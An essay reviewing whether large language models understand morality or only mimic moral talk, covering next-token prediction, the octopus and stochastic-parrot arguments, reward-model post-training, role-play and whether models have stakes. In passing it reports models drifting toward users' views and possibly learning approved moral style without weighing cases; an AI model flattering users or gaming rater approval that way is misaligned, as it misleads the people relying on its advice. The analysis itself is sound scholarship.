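# Do language models only mimic moral discourse? The case from next-token prediction and the replies to it

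## What it means to say a model only mimics moral talk

Large language models are trained on very large collections of human writing, and many people now ask them for moral advice. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models have any moral understanding when they give it. Sceptics hold that a model only reproduces the way people talk about right and wrong. Functionalists define a mental state such as understanding by what it does, not by what it is made of. They reply that a system understands if its answers respond reliably to moral reasons, and that understanding requires nothing more.

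When someone asks a chatbot whether it is acceptable to lie to a coworker to avoid embarrassment, it often replies in calm, careful prose that honesty builds trust, deception erodes relationships and openness helps organisations function, according to IBM's online article *The AI ethics illusion*. This is sensible advice, if a little bland, and a friend might have given it. We would assume that the friend had thought about the coworker and the lie. What would make the same sentences an imitation when they come from a chatbot?

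One workable definition is that a model only mimics moral talk when its output looks like moral judgement but does not depend on the moral reasons in the case. If someone asks whether to lie to a coworker, those reasons might be that the coworker may act on something false, or that the matter is too small to justify a lie. A friend who responds to these reasons and a model that only mimics moral talk could give the same advice word for word.

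### How a model comes to produce moral text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "embarrassment" might take two or three. For any stretch of text, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, which is called next-token prediction. During training, developers run the model over an enormous number of passages, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the loss function, a quantity that falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write a reply, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get a different answer on a second run, and sometimes the opposite verdict.

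A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues text. Given the question about the coworker, it may go on with a columnist's reply, three more questions from the same quiz, or a forum quarrel, because human documents continue in all of these ways. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, and on ratings and rewards from people or other AI systems, until it usually answers questions helpfully.

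A model could therefore learn to imitate moral talk at two stages. It could pick up moral phrases from the people who wrote its training text during next-token prediction, and it could learn from its raters, during post-training, to answer in a manner that people approve of. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, hold that these two stages together have already solved at least one kind of moral reasoning, up to a point.

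### Three claims that sceptics run together

The training claim is that next-token prediction can yield nothing but imitation, however good the answers become. Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, comes close to it when he tells IBM that "what we are seeing is not moral reasoning", because models generate the most plausible continuation of a prompt from the statistics of text. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, writing that nothing in the training objective *requires* a model to weigh the values at stake. That is hard to dispute, but a model could weigh them without being required to, and it would take a further argument to show that it cannot.

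The behaviour claim is the empirical claim that existing models act like imitators, whatever training could produce in principle. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), for example, sorted the moral explanations of 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages, roughly the reverse of the human pattern, regardless of model size or dilemma. In some models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that post-training gives a model the rhetoric of mature moral thought without the development that leads people to it. It rightly presents this as an inference from a correlation, since a competent system whose raters liked high-minded language would also be expected to use it uniformly.

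The stakes claim is about what a moral judgement is. Someone who lies to a coworker has to go on working with her, whereas nothing happens to the model however it answers. In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe a strong sense of moral competence that applies only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. They write that current models lack it. Some philosophers go further and hold that moral judgement requires first-hand acquaintance with joy and suffering. If any of this is right, improving a model's answers will not make it capable of moral judgement.

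Each of these claims could be true while the other two were false. Suppose next-token prediction can produce only imitation. Today's assistants have also gone through post-training, and if that stage supplied what prediction could not, their behaviour might follow moral reasons closely. And making moral judgments might not require having anything at stake. Or suppose only the behaviour claim is true. Then current models imitate like a student who has memorised the sample answers before learning the subject, and more training of the same kind would fix this.

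A scholar of kosher law who is not Jewish and keeps none of the rules illustrates the stakes claim on its own. If asked whether a dish is permitted, she will rule according to its ingredients and how the cook prepared them, however the question is worded. A model might relate to morality as she relates to the dietary laws. Prediction would have been enough to give it that ability, and no experiment would show it to be imitating, but under the stakes claim it would still be reporting on morality from outside.

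If a model reverses its verdict when a tester rewords the question, the reversal directly supports the behaviour claim. It supports the training claim only indirectly, if at all, because a better model with the same kind of training might give the same verdict both times. It has no bearing on the stakes claim.

### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities (*Nature*, February 2026) gave the debate much of its current vocabulary. They define moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence more loosely, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a flawless mimic would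 also have. The stricter definition is more useful here because it allows that a model could answer well and still only be mimicking moral talk.

There is now little doubt that language models can perform well at giving moral advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice on twenty dilemmas from his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. Readers who did not know the source of the advice found the model's more useful in 57% of choices. The figure was 55.5% among an expert panel of academics and clergy, but the panel had only eleven members and the result could easily be due to chance. The newspaper published all the dilemmas after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised Appiah's answers. But the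 researchers had put one of his replies into the prompt to match the styles, so the model's advice imitated his at least in style. The experiment measured whether people found the advice useful, and it could not show how the model produced it.

Haas and her co-authors call that difficulty the facsimile problem, the possibility that a model imitates reasoning without genuine understanding. Freire and colleagues later treat it as a problem for the observer, who cannot easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes a model that copies the surface of moral reasoning but lacks stable commitments. Freire and colleagues' reading seems safer because it leaves open what happens inside models and explains why good answers cannot settle the question.

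Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and one of the co-authors, explained the worry to the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). "You can perform well but not understand," he said. Models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard test questions of moral psychology and the commentary on them. He and his co-authors therefore want new questions that no model has seen, including some that a model can't pass by guessing what the questioner would like to hear. They also point out that models can be brittle. In one case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or choose from a list. May does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, because he sees too little evidence for it so far, but he thinks that "future AI systems might", which is why he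 wants the tests.

Wasson and colleagues show that a model's moral judgments can look consistent on average but prove inconsistent when examined more closely. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongs (physical harm, unfairness, disloyalty and so on), asked which was worse, and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer. A judge who weighs such wrongs should be able to rank them, so if harm is worse than unfairness and unfairness is worse than disloyalty, harm should be worse than disloyalty. When the researchers averaged all the results, four of the five models produced a ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people would rank them. But that average ranking did not match the results from any of the twelve sets of questions that went into it. Only 36 of the 60 sets across the five models fitted any single ranking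 even loosely, and in 26 of 30 comparisons the ranking or the pattern of failures changed when the two wrongs swapped places in the question.

The researchers note that people also reverse their answers when the order changes. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so this is a test of snap judgement. Passing it would not have proved competence either, because a process with no moral content could produce a consistent ranking.

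Performance can also understate ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky originally distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. A slip of the tongue does not show that someone has forgotten the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to machines, noting that a base model may fail a test of tracking other people's mistaken beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, yet show the ability in the probabilities it gives to different completions.

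Zhu and Lazar think that something similar has happened with moral reasoning. One benchmark scored models' free-form analyses of dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers, and three leading models scored about 70%. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write their own checklists, these covered 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. So the models had left out considerations they could supply on request. It is less clear how far this counts against the sceptic, because a good imitator of moral writing should also be able to list the considerations that usually come up in such cases.

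### What each view predicts

A single answer cannot show whether a model only mimics moral talk, so researchers change the question and track the model's judgment of whether an act is wrong or who is at fault.

The simplest change is to the wording. Replacing "coworker" with "colleague" or reordering the sentences changes nothing morally relevant, so a verdict based on reasons should stay the same. A mimic's verdict may change, because different words appear in different kinds of document, where people reach different conclusions. A tester first has to run the unchanged prompt several times to see how often the verdict changes by chance. Libert and colleagues ran each version a hundred times with nine recent models in three simulated jobs. In the most extreme case, paraphrase alone shifted how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points.

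Changing the asker is a trickier test, because who is asking sometimes matters morally, as when a doctor has duties that a bystander lacks. A model that understands morality can therefore be expected to keep its verdict only where the asker's identity makes no moral difference. The lie is no better because the person asking told it, or because he mentions that he votes conservative. If the model is imitating conversations in which people agree with each other, its verdict will drift towards the asker's view. There is some sign of this in ordinary use. IBM reports that Anthropic studied more than 300,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude and found that the model typically aligned with the user's values and strongly resisted a request in only about 3% of cases. But most requests give no cause for resistance.

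When the morally relevant facts change, the verdict ought to change too. In May's example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives a harder case. A mother with late-stage dementia, in the last days of her life, wakes every morning terrified and asks for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The stock reply that honesty builds trust misses nearly everything that matters here. Libert and colleagues add that when a single fact varies by degree, such as the size of a harm, the verdict may flip once as the harm grows but should not flip back and forth.

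A mimic will pass some of these tests. Surprise parties are common in human writing, and so is the view that they excuse a lie, so a model could get that case right by imitation alone. Better tests use unfamiliar cases, or cases in which the wording suggests one verdict and the facts support another. Few existing tests do this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features, so the model does not have to find them itself.

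## The argument from training on next-token prediction

The case for the training claim, that next-token prediction can yield nothing but imitation, starts with the loss function. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, the average loss is

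L = −(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gives 0.5 and 2.30 when it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The formula includes the model's probabilities and the words people wrote, but no term for whether what they wrote was true or right.

### Two communities and one sentence

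Suppose the training text includes many posts with the sentence "Lying to spare someone's feelings is ...", always completed with either "kind" or "wrong". Members of an etiquette forum wrote 60% of these posts and chose "kind" in 80% of them. Members of a forum devoted to blunt honesty wrote the other 40% and chose "kind" in 10% of them. The share of all the posts with "kind" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

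If the model has no other information and gives "kind" a probability of q, its average loss on that word is −0.52 ln q − 0.48 ln(1 − q). This is lowest when q is 0.52, where the loss is 0.69. A model that followed the etiquette forum and gave 0.8 would average 0.89. Training therefore pushes the model towards 52%, a figure that describes neither community. Over many runs, the model will complete the sentence with "kind" about half the time and "wrong" the other half.

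Now suppose that 45% of the honesty forum's posts and 5% of the etiquette forum's open with the words "Straight talk:". Then 0.4 × 0.45 = 18% of all posts have this opening and come from the honesty forum, and 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% have it and come from the etiquette forum. So six in seven posts with the opening come from the honesty forum. If the opening indicates only which forum a post comes from, the best probability for "kind" falls to (1/7) × 0.8 + (6/7) × 0.1 = 0.20. On these posts, a model that stayed at 52% would have an average loss of 0.72, and one that shifted to 20% would have an average loss of 0.50.

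The lie is the same in both cases. The best predictor changed its answer because of a clue about who was talking. Real prompts contain many such clues, including vocabulary, spelling and politics, and some experimenters supply one directly by telling a model to answer as a liberal or a conservative. We should therefore expect a model that does well at next-token prediction to produce fluent moral text that suits its audience, even if it has no grasp of what is wrong with lying.

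Researchers still rely on this premise. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) write that because models are built primarily to predict words, they tend to reproduce the most common patterns of usage, including implicit ones. If male names appear more often near the word "philosopher", a model asked to describe a philosopher will probably describe a man. They also point out that people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the rates are equivalent, and that other researchers have found the same framing bias in language models. If people judge "she spared his feelings" more gently than "she lied to him", a good predictor will reproduce that difference.

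Dentella and her co-authors expect models to amplify the biases in their training text. In the example, the best predictor keeps the minority view at 48%. The majority view's share grows only if the system always picks the most probable word, which would raise it from 52% of the posts to 100% of the answers.

### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument that this kind of training cannot teach a model what words mean comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between forms and communicative intents. Communicative intents are the purposes people have in speaking, such as getting someone to open a window. On their account, understanding a sentence means recovering the intent from the form. Because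 text contains only forms, they argue, a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn how forms relate to intents, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. While A chats about her day, the octopus gets by, because that sort of talk is mainly social. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but B often answered similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only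 a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier messages made sense only because A gave them meaning.

The octopus story is easily retold with moral words. A writes that her brother once lied to her and that she has never forgiven him. The octopus replies "That was wrong of him", because it has seen B answer similar messages that way. On Bender and Koller's account, the octopus has never encountered lying or forgiveness, and it has no purpose in calling the brother's conduct wrong, whereas B would have meant to take A's side. The missing purpose matters more here than in the coconut example, because philosophers disagree about whether "wrong" refers to anything in the world, but hardly anyone denies that people use the word to condemn.

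The octopus would also go undetected for longer when giving moral advice than when giving engineering advice, because a badly designed catapult falls apart. If A asks whether she may eat some food that an earlier visitor left behind with his name on it, the octopus can reply that we should respect other people's property. A might go hungry for no good reason, and nothing would happen to reveal that the advice was bad.

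Later models' success with the bear emergency and with questions about images does not refute the argument, which covers only systems that learn solely from predicting text. Today's assistants have had other training. In 2019 Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give ordinary advice about bears. Bender and Koller also proposed a test in which a model that has never seen text matched with pictures must answer questions about a photograph. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that later models do answer questions about images. Bender and Koller allowed that photographs, or conversations marked for whether they succeeded, could supply some of the missing meaning.

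It is hard to say what would refute the argument from next-token prediction. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from unpaired text in two languages. They write that if these became as accurate as programs trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and their argument would have the surprising consequence that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone could similarly argue that if a text-only model gave excellent moral advice, this would show that such advice does not require understanding. This position is consistent, and it resembles the distinction between moral performance and moral competence. But Bender and Koller also claim that a text-only system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and that claim means little if every test a model passes is then judged not sensitive enough.

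A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They called a language model a stochastic parrot (stochastic means governed by chance) because it stitches together forms from its training text according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Readers see coherence in the result because people interpret any text by building a picture of whoever wrote it, even when nobody did. *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) profile of Bender in *New York* magazine, reports that Google withdrew its approval of the paper and that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's ethical AI team, lost their jobs. Both women believe that this was retaliation.

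The parrots paper has more to say about morality than the octopus paper, because much of it concerns whose writing the models learn from. GPT-2's developers collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Facts like these determine the weights that the example above set at 60 and 40. A single word can also express a judgement, as when a writer calls a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", and a model that learns the association will repeat the judgement. The paper also warns of value-lock, in which models preserve older attitudes after people have moved on. It mentions the #MeToo movement, which led people to reconsider sexual conduct that many had treated as acceptable. If half the etiquette forum's members changed their minds about white lies last month, a model trained on years of older posts would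 hardly change its predictions.

The unrepresentative training data is good evidence that a model's moral views come from a particular group of people. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand those views, since people also learn their morals from an unrepresentative set of parents, friends and teachers. The difference between a model and a person, according to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", is that the model's text isn't based on communicative intent or on any representation of the world or the reader. The paper bases this claim on the training data, which never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

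Others reject the theory of meaning behind both papers. Weil reports that Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, thinks one can give the meaning of a word by describing the contexts in which it appears. If he is right, the octopus has learned a great deal about "cruel", because it knows that the word goes with needless pain and that people use it to accuse and sometimes have to withdraw the accusation. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, argue that the critics wrongly treat meaning and understanding as single, uniform things that a system either has or lacks. They think language models acquire one type of understanding, knowledge of the structure of language, and see no theoretical reason not to count it as real. Bender and Koller had already answered that when philosophers say meaning is use, they mean use by people who want to convey something,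 not patterns in a collection of text.

This is partly a disagreement about the word "meaning", and resolving it would not show whether a model only mimics moral talk. A model could lack meaning by Bender and Koller's definition and still give verdicts that depend on who promised what to whom.

### Generalising from similar cases

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the problem. They start from distributional semantics, the theory that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and treat language models as learning this kind of similarity. But two situations can raise the same moral concern without being worded alike. Their example is "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed", which the dataset classifies as offences against authority. They call this mismatch the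 pragmatic dilemma, after pragmatics, the study of what people convey in context beyond the literal meaning of their words.

In the first experiment they used BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They trained it on 7,500 examples to sort situations by moral foundation. Moral foundations are a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, that some psychologists think underlie moral judgement. In a separate run it sorted rules of thumb, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs." For comparison, they also trained it to tell positive sentences from negative ones. BERT did much worse on new moral examples than on those it had trained on, even for the rules of thumb, where it got almost all the training examples right. The gap was much smaller for sentiment. They then reduced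 the moral labels to two and increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000. Accuracy on new sentiment examples rose towards 100%, but it did not improve on one moral dataset and improved only slightly on the other.

The second experiment used two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained them on 10,000 situations to write a rule of thumb or a short judgement such as "You should". Training them to name the moral foundation first generally improved their answers. The researchers then compared each new situation with a sample of training situations, measuring how similar the model's internal states were for the two. In every setting, for more than 90% of the new situations, the model was more inclined to give the answers that belonged to the more similar training situations. In some settings this held for nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that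 even the improved models generalise by similarity, as they do with sentiment, and that this is the main obstacle to their acquiring moral reasoning.

The experiments show that these small models depended heavily on similar examples. But I don't think it follows that they learned nothing about morality, since people, including judges, often reason from similar cases too. It matters which similarities the models relied on. The researchers compared internal states, and if training had given two broken promises similar internal states, we would want the model to extend its verdict from one to the other.

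The researchers did check for this by counting how many of the ten most helpful training situations shared a moral foundation with the new one. But when they ran the same check on sentiment, only about half of the helpful examples had the same label as the new sentence, which is roughly chance with two labels. By this measure, the models would also seem unable to classify sentiment, which they do very well. The plateau in moral accuracy may also be partly due to the labels. Not telling your mother that you smoke weed could as easily be a matter of honesty as of authority, and no amount of training will teach a model to predict labels that people would assign differently. The researchers also used only situations with a single moral foundation, and they acknowledge that real ones often involve several.

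### What the loss function leaves open

Sceptics often argue that a language model only predicts the next token, so it cannot be reasoning about right and wrong. The philosophers Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. A critic describes a system's operations in simple, unflattering terms and concludes that the system lacks some higher capacity. But a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings and can still produce harmony, and someone could describe a brain as nothing but neurons firing. The critic also needs to show that a system that works this way cannot have the capacity.

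The loss function sets a target but does not determine how the model reaches it. In the example of the two forums, a model could reach 52% and 20% by storing every post and counting, by learning which phrases go with which forum, or by representing what it is to hurt someone and how each forum's members feel about that. All three methods would give the same loss on those posts. It would be a mistake to assume that a model uses the first merely because it is the easiest to describe.

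Bender and Koller avoid this fallacy. They argue that the capacity should be missing because text contains only one side of the relation to be learned. Their argument fails only if text carries enough indirect information about the other side, or if the understanding that matters for moral judgement doesn't depend on that side. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper is more vulnerable to this objection. It infers from the absence of listeners in the training data that there is no model of the world behind the text, but a language model might build one because it helps with prediction.

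Avoiding the fallacy does not show that models understand anything. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the assumption that they don't and looking for evidence against it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored a sensible answer to everything anyone might say to it. Its conversation would be indistinguishable from an adult's, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Language models can certainly memorise, since neural networks can learn millions of randomly assigned labels, which follow no rule. Millière and Buckner think that models also blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. According to them, many empiricist philosophers have thought that sufficiently flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of rational decision-making.

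There is also a positive reason to expect next-token prediction to teach a model something about moral reasons. Posts on the etiquette forum used "kind" 80% of the time, but suppose the rate varies with the situation. When the feelings are those of a dying man who asks whether his estranged son has called, 95% of the posts use "kind". When they are those of a colleague who has asked for frank comments on her job application, only 65% do. If the two situations are equally common, a model that gives "kind" a probability of 80% in both has an average loss of 0.50, and one that tells them apart has an average loss of 0.42. So the loss falls when the model's output depends on a morally relevant fact. Long texts offer many more opportunities to reduce the loss in this way. To predict how an advice columnist will end her reply, for example, it helps to keep track of who promised what to whom in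 the letter.

But the loss also falls when the model tracks morally irrelevant facts that influence what people write. If forum members are more forgiving when a liar is rich, the best predictor will predict more forgiving replies in those cases. Training on next-token prediction makes a model sensitive to whatever influences human writers, in proportion to how much it influences them, and moral reasons are only some of those influences.

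A model may also rely on clues that are simpler than the reasons. Bender and Koller describe a test of understanding arguments on which BERT did surprisingly well by relying on particular words that happened to go with the right answers. When other researchers added versions of the test items with one part negated, its score dropped to chance. So models trained by prediction might follow the reasons in some kinds of case and surface clues in others, and we can find out which only by experiment.

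Some of those experiments examine the model's internal activity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral structure beneath the "moral mimicry" in seven base models and the seven assistants that developers had made from them. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed short moral scenarios, and for each of five moral foundations they computed a direction along which those scenarios differed from the rest. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated the relevant posts from a baseline of mere social conventions. The structure therefore existed before post-training, which strengthened it in some models and weakened it in others. When the researchers added a direction to a model's internal activity, its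 answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. This counts against the idea that models only match surface wording. But some of the separations were slight, and a good mimic also needs to tell talk about loyalty from talk about fairness, which it can do without having a view on either. To show moral competence, an experiment of this kind would have to find that a fact in a case, such as a promise, changes the model's internal state and that this change alters the verdict.

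### Training on approval

In the common method of post-training that Millière and Buckner describe, people rank several replies to the same prompt, for instance by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. The target becomes what the raters prefer, rather than what the people who wrote the training text would have said next. A ranking also records how a reader reacted to a text, which is at least close to the information about successful communication that Bender and Koller thought might supply some meaning.

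Sceptics can reply that a model can win approval just as easily by imitation. The reward model scores the words of a reply, not how the language model arrived at them. Suppose raters like replies that acknowledge both sides, mention trust and close gently. Learning this manner will raise a model's score in almost every conversation about morality, whereas learning to weigh the case will raise it only where raters would have noticed a mistake. We might then expect the model to learn the manner first, and perhaps little else. The "moral ventriloquism" that *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* claims to find would be one result. Millière and Buckner themselves say that the method depends heavily on the quality of the comparisons and of the reward model.

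This shows that post-training could teach moral style alone, but not that it does. If a man asks a chatbot how to spare his wife's feelings, and mentions that he has gambled away their savings without her knowing, a gentle reply about kindness and tact would be terrible advice, and most raters would see that. If raters see many such cases, replies that take the facts into account will score higher than replies that only sound moral. The sceptic's reply is more convincing for subtle cases, where a careless rater would approve of wrong advice as readily as right advice.

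### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) instead describes a chatbot as playing a part when it gives its opinion. A developer can make a chatbot from a base model by putting a hidden introduction before the conversation, saying that what follows is a dialogue with, for example, a helpful and polite assistant. The model then continues the text as someone of that description might. The introduction indicates who is speaking, as "Straight talk:" did in the example.

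Shanahan and his co-authors compare the model to an improvising performer more than to an actor with a script, because it does not settle on one character in advance. At any point many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game chooses an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot produces answers that fit the previous ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects that all fit, because it never chose one. One could test a moral verdict in the same way, by asking for the main reason behind it and regenerating the reply. If the reason were loyalty on one attempt and honesty on the next, we should doubt that either had produced the verdict. Shanahan and his co-authors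 note that a chatbot could avoid the problem in the game by writing down its object in a hidden monologue, and many current models do write out some reasoning before they answer.

On this view, a chatbot's character may condemn lying, but the model has no beliefs of its own, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model thinks lying is wrong. Users who manipulate a chatbot into saying vicious things have not uncovered what the model really thinks either, because with these systems "it is role-play all the way down". The paper is about base models, and it acknowledges that companies use post-training as well as prompts to give their chatbots a friendly persona. Training that makes one character much more stable than the rest would weaken the comparison with improvisation, though it need not turn the character's opinions into the model's own.

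Role-play need not be mere mimicry, because a model could play a character and still respond to moral reasons. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that when someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France, the best way to stay in character as a knowledgeable assistant is to say "Paris". Someone playing a chess master against a strong opponent has to find good moves. Similarly, the best way to stay in character as a wise adviser is to give wise advice, which is hard to do on an unfamiliar problem without attending to the facts that matter. The advice can also still do harm when a character gives it. Shanahan and his co-authors concede something similar about chatbots that can send email, where the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

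The role-play view does cast doubt on whether the moral opinion belongs to anyone. A user can lead the chatbot to play a different character, sometimes without meaning to, and that character may defend the opposite opinion just as well. Similarly, we would not conclude that an actor believes in honesty just because he argued for it well on stage.

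## The argument that nothing is at stake for a model

Sceptics often say that nothing is at stake for a language model. An actor who argues for honesty on stage also has a life outside the theatre, where people lie to him and he can lose friends by lying to them, whereas a chatbot has no such life. But the phrase "nothing is at stake" can mean several things.

Suppose a woman has lied to a coworker. She could lose the coworker's trust or even her job, so she has a stake in what she does. If she comes to think that the lie was wrong, that judgement will probably move her to own up, or at least to be more honest next time. She may also feel guilty. Sceptics say that a language model has no stakes, because nothing can go well or badly for it, and no motivation, because its moral verdicts do not move it. They also say that it feels nothing.

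Some of these can exist without the others. A company can go bankrupt, and its policies affect what it does, but it has no feelings apart from those of its employees. A mouse can feel pain and has a life to lose, but it makes no moral judgements. A severely depressed man may judge that he ought to visit his sick mother, and feel guilty about not going, but still lack the motivation to get out of bed. A model might have one of the three and not the others, so each needs its own argument.

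### Having something to lose

The best-known remark about stakes comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes, he reasoned that a computer has no sense of self, so no experience can diminish or enlarge it, and that some of what people say makes sense only to someone who can feel diminished, through guilt, shame or embarrassment. As an example, Haugeland describes an incident that a translator could not put into German properly without understanding why it was embarrassing.

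Haugeland was trying to explain why the language programs of his day failed. In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he contrasts this with the philosopher John Searle's argument that such programs would have understood nothing even if they had worked beautifully. A program's success can therefore be evidence against Haugeland but not against Searle. Today's chatbots usually translate embarrassing stories competently and can explain what makes them embarrassing. They are surely drawing on the writing of people who do get embarrassed, but that means a system can pick up the ability second-hand, without a sense of self.

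Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, took up Haugeland's phrase in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which requires a commitment to getting the world right and a willingness to answer for getting it wrong. On this view, a hospital program could reliably warn that a patient is allergic to penicillin without caring whether the patient lives, or whether there is a patient at all. Applied to morality, the argument is:

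1. A moral judgement is one that the judge answers for, so it has to matter to the judge whether the judgement is right.
2. Nothing matters to a language model.
3. Therefore, a language model does not make moral judgements.

The argument requires someone making a moral judgment to have a stake in judging well, not a personal interest in the case. We expect a trial judge to withdraw if she owns shares in the defendant's company, and we can condemn slavery in ancient Rome although it no longer affects us. But the Roman example suggests that the stake in judging well can be very small. Someone with a mistaken opinion about Roman slavery will probably never suffer for it, and her only stake, if she has one, is that she would mind being wrong. The argument then depends on what minding is, and whether a system could mind without feeling anything.

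Developers reward some answers and not others during training, but this doesn't show that a model has something to lose. The rewards only adjust the model, and an ordinary conversation usually involves no adjustment. If a chatbot's advice ruins one user's marriage, the model will answer the next user just as it would have before. The company may later retrain or withdraw the model, but we would need a further reason to think that this would be bad for the model.

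The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 to build machines for which things could go badly. Living things must keep their temperature, blood chemistry and other conditions within narrow limits or they die. Man and Damasio think that feelings help animals with this regulation, which biologists call homeostasis. They suggested making robots from soft, vulnerable materials with sensors throughout, so that the robots would also have to look after themselves. If this is feasible, machines lack stakes only because of how people have built them so far. But it is not obvious that such a robot would be any closer to moral judgement. It would have a reason to protect itself, as a mouse does, but it would still need to learn why it should protect anyone else.

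### Decisions and remorse

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, has a different idea of what is missing. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral decision belongs to a particular person in a way that other decisions do not.

Sparrow imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will most likely live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If Adam tells them to stop, his father will most likely die and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a garage diagnose a noise in his car. Brian and Charles seem sensible,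 but Adam seems shallow. Sparrow explains that anyone with the right skills could solve Brian's or Charles's problem for him, but nobody can make Adam's decision for him. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about what he did, and it won't help that he had the best advice available.

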